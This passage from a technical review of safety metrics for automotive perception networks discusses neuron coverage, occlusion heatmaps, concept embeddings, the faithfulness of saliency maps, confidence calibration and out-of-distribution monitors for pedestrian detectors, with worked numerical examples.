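Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual reasoning for coverage, which is that a high value suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, leaving a lower chance of undetected errors. Critics have questioned this reasoning since 2019. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that adversarial examples are everywhere in the finely divided space these metrics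 define, while natural images are very sparse. A search for new activations can therefore easily find images that fool the network, even if coverage is unrelated to the network's ordinary errors. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much broader experiment, with 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They used two attack methods, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which change pixels slightly to make a network err. To raise neuron coverage, they added a term that pushes the neurons of a layer towards equal activity. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. At a threshold of 0.2, they obtained these values:

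| Network | Task | Correlation, CW | Correlation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | Handwritten digits | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10 | Handwritten digits | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Conv1DNet | Handwritten digits | none calculated | −0.37 |
| Conv2DNet | Handwritten digits | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| ResNet56 | Small photographs | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | Small photographs | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2 | Steering a car | −0.17 | −0.16 |
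| DAVE2-N | Steering a car | none calculated | −0.10 |

Across all four thresholds, only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and both came from the same network under the same attack. Another 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 of 64 results). The stop signs that Sahu and Carlan altered to produce new activation patterns may also have become less natural.

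The negative correlations partly reflect how Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage. The term they added to increase it competes with the attack, whose average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. The experiment is good evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets of ordinary photographs, which no such term has altered. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider neuron coverage useless.

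Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether retraining on images that raise coverage produces better networks than retraining on images that don't. They used nine image classifiers and four data sets, which contained digits, small photographs, house numbers and satellite images. A tool randomly altered training images, for example by rotating or blurring them. Yang and colleagues collected the altered images that the network misclassified, separated those that raised coverage from those that didn't, and retrained on each group. They found no significant difference between the resulting networks on 11 measures, mostly of robustness, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. They report no correlation coefficients for this comparison, and a lack of significance doesn't prove that the groups are equally useful.

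Attacks that use the network's gradients found significantly more failures than the coverage-driven tool. But retraining on images from those attacks lowered accuracy on the failure cases that the tool had found. The tool therefore finds a different kind of failure. This is a reason to test with varied alterations, such as rotation and changes in brightness, but not to prefer alterations that raise coverage.

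Some evidence supports coverage criteria. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapts the aviation criterion MC/DC to neurons and reports that the resulting tests exposed undesired behaviour in networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. One of these criteria, sign-sign coverage, requires tests in which a change of sign in one neuron changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. These results show that coverage-guided tests can find failures, but not that they find more than other tests requiring the same effort. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computing time for sign-sign coverage grows with the square of the number of images, so ten times as many images take about 100 times as long.

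*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) concludes that structural coverage, which counts neurons or connections, and non-structural coverage, such as surprise, complement each other. This supports using several metrics to look for gaps in testing, but not treating any one of them as a measure of safety.

A more basic objection from safety engineers is that many test criteria, including neuron coverage, lack a concrete connection to dependability (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021, *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*). A carmaker can derive a permitted miss rate from a tolerable accident rate, but it has no comparable way to derive a requirement of, say, 90% neuron coverage.

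### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to propose new coverage criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes some that count clusters of activations or paths through several layers. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still bases its argument on the comparison with program code.

Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage (NLC), one of the leading newer criteria, introduced in 2023. NLC has no threshold and measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, individually and together. For a single neuron, it equals the variance. If two test images produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage drops even though the test set has grown.

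NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any image that would lower the value, but then the order of the images matters. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four images count and the result is 62.5. If they come last, they are ignored and the result is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets, NLC varied by up to 10.42%. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

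Kim and colleagues also created a set of slightly manipulated images on which the classifier's predictions stayed the same. This set killed 46 of the 101 mutants, compared with 44 for the ordinary test set, although NLC's designers had treated such a set as weaker. The difference is small, but it shows that a test set can be useful even when the manipulations leave predictions unchanged. They conclude that coverage is not the same as the ability to reveal faults, and recommend comparing criteria on real or deliberately introduced faults.

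As of October 2026, the evidence is against using neuron coverage as a testing target for image classifiers. It is still unclear whether any newer criterion reliably predicts failures, and this is hard to settle because few real faults have been documented.

### Which conclusions apply to detectors

The experiments by Harel-Canada, Yang, Kim and their colleagues did not include object detectors. The steering networks are closer to perception in a car, as is TaxiNet, a network for guiding an aircraft on the ground. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) evaluated six coverage metrics on TaxiNet and several image classifiers in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*.

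The mathematical objections concern the formulas, so they apply to detectors without further experiment. Whatever the network's task, a threshold changes the result and NLC depends on the order of images. The correlations are harder to apply to detectors because they relate coverage to wrong classes or steering angles, while a detector fails by missing pedestrians or drawing boxes where there is no object.

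Neuron coverage may well be even less informative for detectors. The layer from the previous section, with 64 filters at 480 × 270 positions, has about 8.3 million outputs. If engineers count each output as a neuron, coverage depends largely on where objects appear in the images. If they count each filter once, a few street scenes may activate all 64. Most of each image shows road, buildings and trees, so a test set without pedestrians could reach high coverage.

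A team can check whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more kinds of failure in its own detector. It could draw 200 test sets of 500 images each from its labelled data, calculate the coverage of each set, and count the different causes of missed pedestrians that each set reveals. The sets must be the same size, because more images increase both coverage and the number of failures found. If the correlation between coverage and the number of causes is close to zero, raising coverage is a poor use of the team's time.

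The mutation score is easier to transfer because it needs only the outputs of the original network and its mutants. Engineers can compare their miss rates, including those for wheelchair users or pedestrians at night.

### Choosing which images to label

Labelling is expensive, so teams also use these metrics to decide which images to label first. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found coverage neither effective nor efficient for ordering test images. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) found that simple scores based on a classifier's confidence worked better than neuron coverage and surprise coverage.

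One such score is 1 minus the confidence of the predicted class. An image with a confidence of 0.55 scores 0.45, so it ranks ahead of an image with a confidence of 0.98, which scores 0.02. For the pedestrian detector, a team could start with images that contain boxes close to the confidence threshold of 0.6. Calculating the score requires no access to the network's internals.

If a detector draws no box around a person in a bear costume, there is no low-confidence box to flag, and confidence scores can't distinguish the image from one of an empty street. Surprise is more promising because the costume may produce unusual activations, though an unusual lorry may score just as high. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) cites a 2020 industrial case study on using surprise to reduce labelling costs in autonomous driving.

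A team can compare the methods on an already labelled random sample by ranking the images with each method and counting how many of the detector's misses are among the top 100. It still needs the random sample afterwards to estimate the miss rate.

### What high and low values mean

These metrics cannot replace a miss rate, because a detector with 98% neuron coverage on its test set may still miss every wheelchair user in it. Low coverage is more useful than high coverage, because engineers can use it to find behaviour that the tests have not exercised.

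| Metric | What a low value means | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage and its refinements | The tests left many neurons or output ranges unused. More varied images may help, unless no realistic image can reach them. | The images produced varied activations at the chosen settings. The detector may still be wrong on many of them. |
| k-activation coverage | Many combinations of neurons did not occur, though some may be impossible. | Most combinations occurred at least once, possibly in very few images. |
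| Activation pattern metric | Images of one scenario activate similar numbers of neurons, whether or not the boxes are correct. | Many images differ from the rest. Engineers should check them for wrong scenario labels, unusual scenes or a weakness in the network. |
| Surprise of one image | The network's activations resemble those in training. An error is still possible. | The image is unusual for the network and worth inspecting, unless it is unrealistic. |
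| Surprise coverage | The test images cover only a narrow range of familiarity. | The test set contains both familiar and unfamiliar images. |
| Mutation score | The test set fails to reveal many of the introduced faults, unless those faults are harmless. | The test set can reveal faults of the kinds introduced. The original network may still have others. |

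## Measuring whether the network relies on the right evidence

A detector can find nearly every pedestrian in a test set while relying on the wrong evidence. In most street images pedestrians stand on a pavement, so a network can lower its training loss by treating the pavement beneath an upright shape as evidence of a person. As with the wheelchair users in the first section, a low overall miss rate can hide the failure. The detector may find everyone on the pavements but only half of the few people on the carriageway, where a car is most likely to hit someone.

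Testing doesn't reveal this habit because the test set comes from the same kind of streets as the training data. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues) points out that test sets are likely to contain similar biases to the training data and don't necessarily reveal a systematic problem such as undue focus on the lower body. Measuring the miss rate separately for each kind of ground would expose the habit, but only if someone had thought to label the ground. Engineers can also examine what the detector reacts to, which may reveal cues that nobody listed.

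### How strongly detectors depend on the background

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured this dependence by pasting unaltered objects onto new backgrounds. It used 1,079 images, each with a single labelled object, from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table shows changes relative to the original images.

| Detector | Average precision retained | Change in misses | Change in number of boxes |
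|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −44% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −43% |
| YOLO26M | 93% | +159% | −36% |

Faster R-CNN missed more than three times as many objects but kept 89% of its average precision, probably in part because its false alarms fell by 42%. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. On the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects with any candidate box in the right place fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%.

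Pasted objects can look artificial, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted unaltered photographs by how often each kind of object occurs in that kind of scene. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most typical fifth, so misses don't simply increase as the surroundings become more unusual. The photographs may also differ in other ways, such as object size, and none of these results come from driving data.

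Using the surroundings can help a detector find pedestrians. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) reports that context lowered the miss rates of earlier pedestrian detectors by 3 to 7 percentage points. For example, a pavement can help a detector recognise someone half hidden by a parked car. Relying on context becomes dangerous when the detector can't find a fully visible person without the pavement. A team can test for this by pasting the same pedestrians onto pavement, grass and asphalt and comparing the miss rates, but only if it already suspects that the detector relies on the pavement.

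### The occlusion heatmap step by step

An occlusion heatmap can suggest what to suspect. Engineers cover one small part of an image at a time and record how the detector responds. For a single pedestrian, the procedure that Cheng and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the original image and note the confidence of the pedestrian's box, for example 0.9.
2. Cover a small square of the image, for example with plain grey, and run the detector again.
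3. Find the boxes that still overlap sufficiently with the true box, and record the highest pedestrian confidence among them at the square's position. If no such box remains, record 0.
4. Move the square and repeat until it has covered every part of the image. The recorded values form the heatmap.
5. Choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and mark every position with a lower value as "hot".

A position is hot if covering that part of the image greatly lowers the detector's confidence. If covering some sky leaves the confidence at 0.89, that position isn't hot. If covering the person's head lowers it to 0.3, that position is hot, as it should be. If covering the pavement beside the person lowers it to 0.4, that position is also hot, and the team has found a suspicious cue.

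The procedure is slow. Moving a square in steps of 20 pixels across an image of 960 × 540 pixels requires 48 × 27 = 1,296 runs of the detector. At 40 ms each, that takes about 52 seconds per image, or 14 hours for 1,000 images. Engineers can use the same runs for every pedestrian in the image. They need only the detector's boxes and confidence values, so they can also examine a detector this way when its supplier keeps the internals secret.

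### Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity

Cheng and colleagues derive two metrics from the heatmap. A position counts as "on the person" if the square covers any part of the person, so the calculation requires labels that trace the person's outline rather than bounding boxes.

interpretation precision = hot positions on the person / all hot positions

occlusion sensitivity = hot positions on the person / all positions on the person

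The example heatmap has nine hot positions, five of which are on the person. Interpretation precision is therefore 5/9, or 0.56, meaning that four of the nine positions the detector relies on lie outside the person. The person takes up 30 positions, so occlusion sensitivity is 5/30, or 0.17.

High interpretation precision is desirable because it means that the detector depends mostly on the person. Occlusion sensitivity should be low, since a high value means that many small obstructions could cause a miss. In the example it is only 0.17, but all five hot positions are on the head, so the detector might miss someone whose head is behind an umbrella or a road sign. If the same body part is hot for many pedestrians, the team should test the detector on images in which something hides that part.

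Both values depend on the threshold. If only two positions in the example fell below 0.2, and both were on the head, interpretation precision at that threshold would be 2/2 = 1, and the four suspicious positions would not be counted. The size of the square also matters. A large square that covers both the feet and the pavement counts as "on the person", so relying on the pavement can raise the score. Teams should fix the threshold and the square size before they compare detectors.

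Some pedestrians have no meaningful interpretation precision. If no single square lowers the confidence below the threshold, there are no hot positions and the score is 0/0. If the detector missed the pedestrian in the original image, there is no detection to explain.

A heatmap can also miss a cue that has a substitute. Suppose a detector can use either pavement or a kerb as evidence of a person. If only one is covered, the detector can still use the other, so neither position becomes hot. Covering both at once would reveal the dependence, but with 1,296 positions there are about 839,000 pairs to test.

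Other heatmaps use gradients, which take far less computing time. *ODAM* (2023) describes a method that explains each edge of a box separately. In one image, a person's leg and the sea horizon misled a detector about where a surfboard ended. In another, the detector reported a motorcycle on top of a person because parts of two real motorcycles were nearby.

Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity are not yet used routinely. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes two industrial projects, one of which detects pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels, and lists neither metric for either project. The background in a tunnel hardly changes, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal that a network depends on it.

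### Testing for human concepts inside the network

Heatmaps show where the important evidence is, but not what the network recognises there. Concept-based metrics test whether an internal layer encodes a concept that people use, such as "head" or "leg". To compute these metrics, engineers need a trained network, access to its activations, and images in which someone has marked the concept.

A concept model is a very simple extra model trained on the output of one of the network's layers, while the network itself stays unchanged. At each position, the layer outputs a list of numbers. The concept model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a concept model for heads might have weights (1.5, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −2. If the layer outputs (2, 0, 1), the sum is 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, which converts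 to 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the model marks this position as "head". The concept model has to be simple because a powerful one could learn to recognise heads by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

Engineers then enlarge the marked area to the size of the image and compare it with the labels. The usual score, set IoU (intersection over union), is the sum of the overlaps across all images divided by the sum of the combined areas. If two images have overlaps of 30 and 10 pixels and combined areas of 60 and 100 pixels, the score is 40/160 = 0.25.

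Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, calculated these scores for two detectors that recognise people in COCO images:

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Leg | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Arm | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Ankle | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Wrist | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The values are low partly because the internal layers have low resolution and the labels are rough lines and points drawn from marked joints. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, notes that an earlier method reported scores of just under 0.05 for body parts, which can be matched by marking every pixel as belonging to the body part. Most of the values in the table are well above that, but EfficientDet's ankle and wrist scores are close to it. Schwalbe also found that networks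 represent a body part similarly whether the person appears large or small, which is encouraging for detecting distant pedestrians.

The 2022 study used the concept models to check the rule that where there is a body part, there should be a person. In one version, the alarm value at a pixel is the confidence for the body part times (1 − the confidence for a person). If the concept model reports a leg with confidence 0.9 and the detector reports a person with confidence 0.1, the alarm value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

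The alarm was modestly better than chance at detecting misses. An image in which the detector had overlooked a substantial part of a person received a higher alarm value than an image without such an error in about 63% of comparisons for Mask R-CNN and 70% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid highlight a setting for EfficientDet that found at least 98% of the images with errors, with a precision of at least 60%. But their other scores suggest that EfficientDet made such errors on nearly 60% of the images, so an alarm on every image would catch all the errors with almost the same precision.

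The images that broke the rule most clearly were more informative. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A team can turn either finding into a specific test.

A high concept score shows that a layer contains information about legs, but the detector may not use it. To test this, engineers can shift the layer's activations slightly in the direction that represents legs and measure how the output changes. Burton and colleagues instead selected parts of a pedestrian detector that responded to the lower body. These parts were active in that region in 80% to 85% of cases on ordinary images, and in 5% to 25% after the researchers masked the lower half of each pedestrian. The drop doesn't prove that they respond specifically to legs, because a blank mask removes all detail. The published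 figures also don't show whether the detector stopped detecting any pedestrians after the masking.

Concept models can also learn the wrong cues. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 concepts in seven networks in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* and found that the concept models frequently relied on the background. Some performed worse on road scenes, so a model for "animal" might fail for an animal crossing a road. To find the cause, engineers can retrain the concept model with random backgrounds. If its score on road scenes recovers, the original training examples were biased; otherwise, the network itself may represent animals on roads poorly.

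It is unclear how well unusual concept results predict detection errors. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) leaves this question to future work.

### Do explanations reflect what the network computes?

The main objection to these methods is that an explanation may look convincing without reflecting the network's computation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for gradient-based heatmaps on image classifiers.

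"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests heatmaps in two ways. The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should then change substantially. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. The new network's heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

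Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Some other heatmaps still looked right after randomisation, although their signed values no longer correlated with the original ones.

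Interpretation precision is unreliable if the explanation method simply traces outlines. The hot area of the heatmap will then follow the pedestrian's body even when the network relies on the pavement, so almost any network will score high.

A method's result on these tests may depend on the images used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) summarises work by Yona and Greenfeld, who repeated the weight test on images that combined several objects and found that Guided Backpropagation passed. Failing the original test is therefore a strong warning about a method, but may not rule it out for every kind of image.

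Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the tests to three object detectors and four gradient-based methods. They gave higher scores when the heatmaps changed more after randomisation, which indicates greater sensitivity to the weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and the other two methods scored 5. The researchers conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. Guided Backpropagation behaves like plain gradients on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector lacks the type of neuron at which the method discards negative values. The ratings come from visual inspection of only 15 detections, and the paper is inconsistent about which combinations of detector and method pass. A team should therefore repeat the tests on its own detector.

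Occlusion heatmaps are less open to this objection because they record the detector's actual outputs. Their weakness is that the network was not trained on images with grey squares, so the square itself may affect the output. Engineers can repeat the procedure with a blurred patch or a piece of nearby road, and trust only the positions that are hot every time.

### The search for a measure of faithfulness

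An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its output. One way to measure this is to remove the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and see how far the model's confidence falls. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9. Removing the top 10% of pixels lowers it to 0.3 for heatmap A and 0.5 for heatmap B, so A seems more faithful. Removing the top 30% lowers it to 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, so B seems more faithful at that threshold.

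Different faithfulness metrics can favour different explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces these disagreements to three choices: what to compare, how to assess each comparison and how to combine the results. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite research from 2020 that tested faithfulness metrics and found them unreliable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem for language models.

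Heatmaps are even harder to evaluate for object detectors because each image contains many boxes, and each box has a position as well as a class. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), many detector studies have to use metrics developed for image classification, and only a few introduce their own. As of October 2026, carmakers therefore have no generally accepted score for proving that a heatmap is faithful. The background experiments by Zlotnikov and colleagues avoid this problem because they count missed objects and don't require an explanation.

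### What the results can support in a safety case

According to Schwalbe's overview of safety methods, a method used to supply evidence must be appropriate, known to work and correctly applied. The second requirement is the hardest for explanation methods to meet. They can still contribute strong evidence of a defect, because engineers can test what they suggest. If a heatmap highlights the pavement, engineers can replace the pavement in the test images and measure the miss rate again. A rise from 2% to 20% confirms that the network relies on the wrong cue, whether or not the heatmap was faithful. The engineers can then add training images with other surroundings.

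Finding no wrong cue is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose engineers examine heatmaps for 300 randomly chosen detections and find no wrong cue. If the heatmaps always reveal a wrong cue when a detection depends on one, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of detections do. If the heatmaps reveal only half of these cases, the limit is 2%. If nobody knows how often the heatmaps reveal them, the engineers can't set a limit from this result.

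A team can estimate this success rate by planting a wrong cue. It could train a copy of the detector on images with a small coloured mark beside every pedestrian, confirm that the copy misses people without the mark, and count how often the heatmap highlights the mark. The estimate will probably be too favourable, since a coloured mark is easier to locate than a cue that combines pavement, kerbs and shadows. Even a method that found every planted mark could not rule out other wrong cues, because it would explain only the detections in the sample and not the pedestrians that the detector missed.

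## Measuring whether the network's confidence can be trusted

A car can treat a doubtful detection more cautiously than a certain one, for example by slowing down until later frames confirm it. This requires meaningful confidence values, but training doesn't guarantee that nine in ten detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Once a large network gets nearly all of its training images right, training can lower the loss further by pushing the confidence of its predictions closer to 1. On new images the network makes more mistakes, but its confidence often stays almost as high.

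### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

*Uncertainty from noisy data* (aleatoric uncertainty) lies in the image itself. A pedestrian 150 metres away in heavy rain may cover only a few pixels, which could just as well show a post. More training images won't resolve this, though a better camera might.

*Uncertainty from lack of knowledge* (epistemic uncertainty) arises when the training data contained few similar cases. For example, a detector trained on few images of wheelchair users can be uncertain about one even when the image is sharp. More training images of wheelchair users help reduce this uncertainty.

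A single network outputs one confidence value per box, and a value of 0.5 could result from either kind of uncertainty. Engineers can convert it to entropy, which is 1 bit at a confidence of 0.5, 0.29 bits at 0.95 or 0.05, and 0 at complete certainty. To separate the two kinds, they need several answers for the same image. One way to get them is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks:

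| Confidence of four networks | Entropy of their average | Average of their entropies (noisy data) | Difference (lack of knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the outputs of all four networks indicate that the image is ambiguous. In the second, each network is nearly certain but their predictions conflict, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. With detectors, engineers also have to match the boxes across networks and decide how to count a network that draws no box.

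Repeated sampling, or Monte Carlo dropout, gets several answers from one network. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. Henriksson (2023) explains in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* that they can instead leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and measure uncertainty by how much the answers vary.

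Both methods take a lot of computing time. Twenty successive runs of 40 ms each take 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Agreement between predictions is also weak evidence that they are correct, because networks trained on similar data tend to make the same confident errors, as Gottschalk and colleagues found.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the detections into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are correct. For a classifier this share is the accuracy, but *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) explains that detectors use precision instead:

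ECE = Σ (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |precision<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here, n<sub>b</sub> is the number of detections in bin b, and N is the total. If a bin holds 100 detections with a mean confidence of 0.90 and 80 of them are correct, its precision is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. With two more bins, the calculation looks like this:

| Detections | Mean confidence | Correct | Precision | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
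|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.075. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, engineers should also report whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence in false boxes can cause unnecessary braking. Underconfidence can cause missed detections. For example, if boxes with a confidence of 0.55 are correct 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.6 discards many real pedestrians.

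Bins with few boxes can show gaps by chance, even when the detector is perfectly calibrated. With ten boxes at a confidence of 0.9, the gap averages 0.07. *Beyond Classification* (2023) replaces the bins with a smooth density estimate, which developers can also use in training to improve calibration.

*Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) describes the Brier score as commonly used alongside ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each box's confidence and its result, which is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a wrong one. If all 100 boxes in the first bin have a confidence of exactly 0.90 and 80 are correct, the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. Correcting the confidence to 0.80 removes the calibration error but lowers the Brier score only to 0.16, because the wrong boxes still have the same confidence as the correct ones.

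A detector can be well calibrated and still often be wrong. If it assigns a confidence of 0.5 to every box and half of the boxes are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its scores can't be used to separate the correct boxes from the wrong ones.

### Box position, box size and missed pedestrians

*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) points out that a detector's calibration depends on the IoU threshold for counting a box as correct, because the threshold changes the precision. If 80 of 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.90 reach an IoU of 0.5 but only 60 reach 0.75, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the gap between confidence and precision from 0.10 to 0.30.

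Calibration can also differ with the position and size of the box. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.90 and 90 of them are correct, so the gap is zero. If all 50 large boxes are correct but only 40 of the 50 small ones are, the detector is underconfident about nearby pedestrians and overconfident about distant ones. The two gaps of 0.10 cancel in the ordinary ECE.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore defines a detection ECE (D-ECE), which groups boxes by position and size as well as confidence. In the example, grouping by size gives a D-ECE of 0.10. In one of the paper's comparisons, a correction method that ignored position had a better ordinary ECE (1.1%) than one that used it (2.2%). The paper recommends that the D-ECE include at least the box properties that the correction method uses. However, using ten levels for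 confidence and five each for horizontal position, vertical position, width and height creates 6,250 cells, so even 10,000 detections leave fewer than two per cell on average.

None of these measures includes missed pedestrians, because a pedestrian without a box has no confidence value. In the six-box example from the first section, the fifth pedestrian would not appear in any bin. A detector that misses 50 of 100 pedestrians, draws no false boxes and gives every box a confidence of 0.99 still has an ECE of only 0.01.

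### Why calibration doesn't carry over to new conditions

Calibration is an average over the test data. Suppose a network outputs 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.90, 80 from daytime images and 20 from night images. If 76 of the daytime boxes and 14 of the night boxes are correct, the overall precision is 0.90, which matches the confidence, but the precision is 0.95 by day and only 0.70 at night.

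If the car later drives more at night and 60% of its boxes come from night images, the precision falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80. The detector is now overconfident by 0.10, although neither the network nor its performance in either condition has changed. An ageing camera or a new kind of road user can cause further errors that the original test didn't cover. Engineers should measure calibration for each slice, and measure it again with recent recordings.

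Engineers can also monitor for shifts away from the training data during operation. *Keep your Distance*, by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, describes SafeML, which collects a batch of recent inputs and measures its statistical distance from the training data. The batch size is set by power analysis, which calculates how many samples are needed to detect a shift of a given size. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in an average with 80% probability takes about 400 independent samples. At 30 frames per second, a car needs about 13 seconds to record 400 frames, and longer to get 400 independent ones. Monitoring at this speed can detect a change in the car's surroundings, but it is far too slow to warn of a single missed pedestrian.

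### Scoring a monitor

A runtime monitor checks individual inputs while the network is operating and raises an alarm if the network should not be trusted. Many monitors give each image a score for how unfamiliar it is, such as the surprise score described earlier.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. If three unfamiliar images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiar ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the unfamiliar image scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

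Like average precision, AUROC covers all thresholds, so many studies also report the false-alarm rate at a single threshold, the one that gives 95% detection. Engineers set the threshold so that the monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar images, then measure the share of familiar images it also flags. In the small example, flagging all three unfamiliar images also flags one of the four familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%.

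Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if errors are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains an error, and a monitor detects 95% of these frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a million frames, it raises 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only about one alarm in 54 is correct.

The risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the monitor rejects more images. Coverage is the share of images that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. If the network makes errors on 100 of 1,000 images and the monitor rejects 200 images, including 70 of those 100, coverage is 80% and risk falls from 10% to 30/800, or 3.75%. Rejecting images at random would leave the risk at about 10%. Repeating the calculation for every rejection threshold gives the curve. Henriksson recommends the curve because safety engineers can set requirements on it directly.

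Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, studied three networks that label every pixel of a street image, all trained on Cityscapes. They fitted a statistical model to the networks' correct outputs and rejected pixels whose outputs were too far from it. They defined risk as 1 minus IoU and required at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage.

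| Test images | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, validation images | 46–93% |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.06–0.6% |

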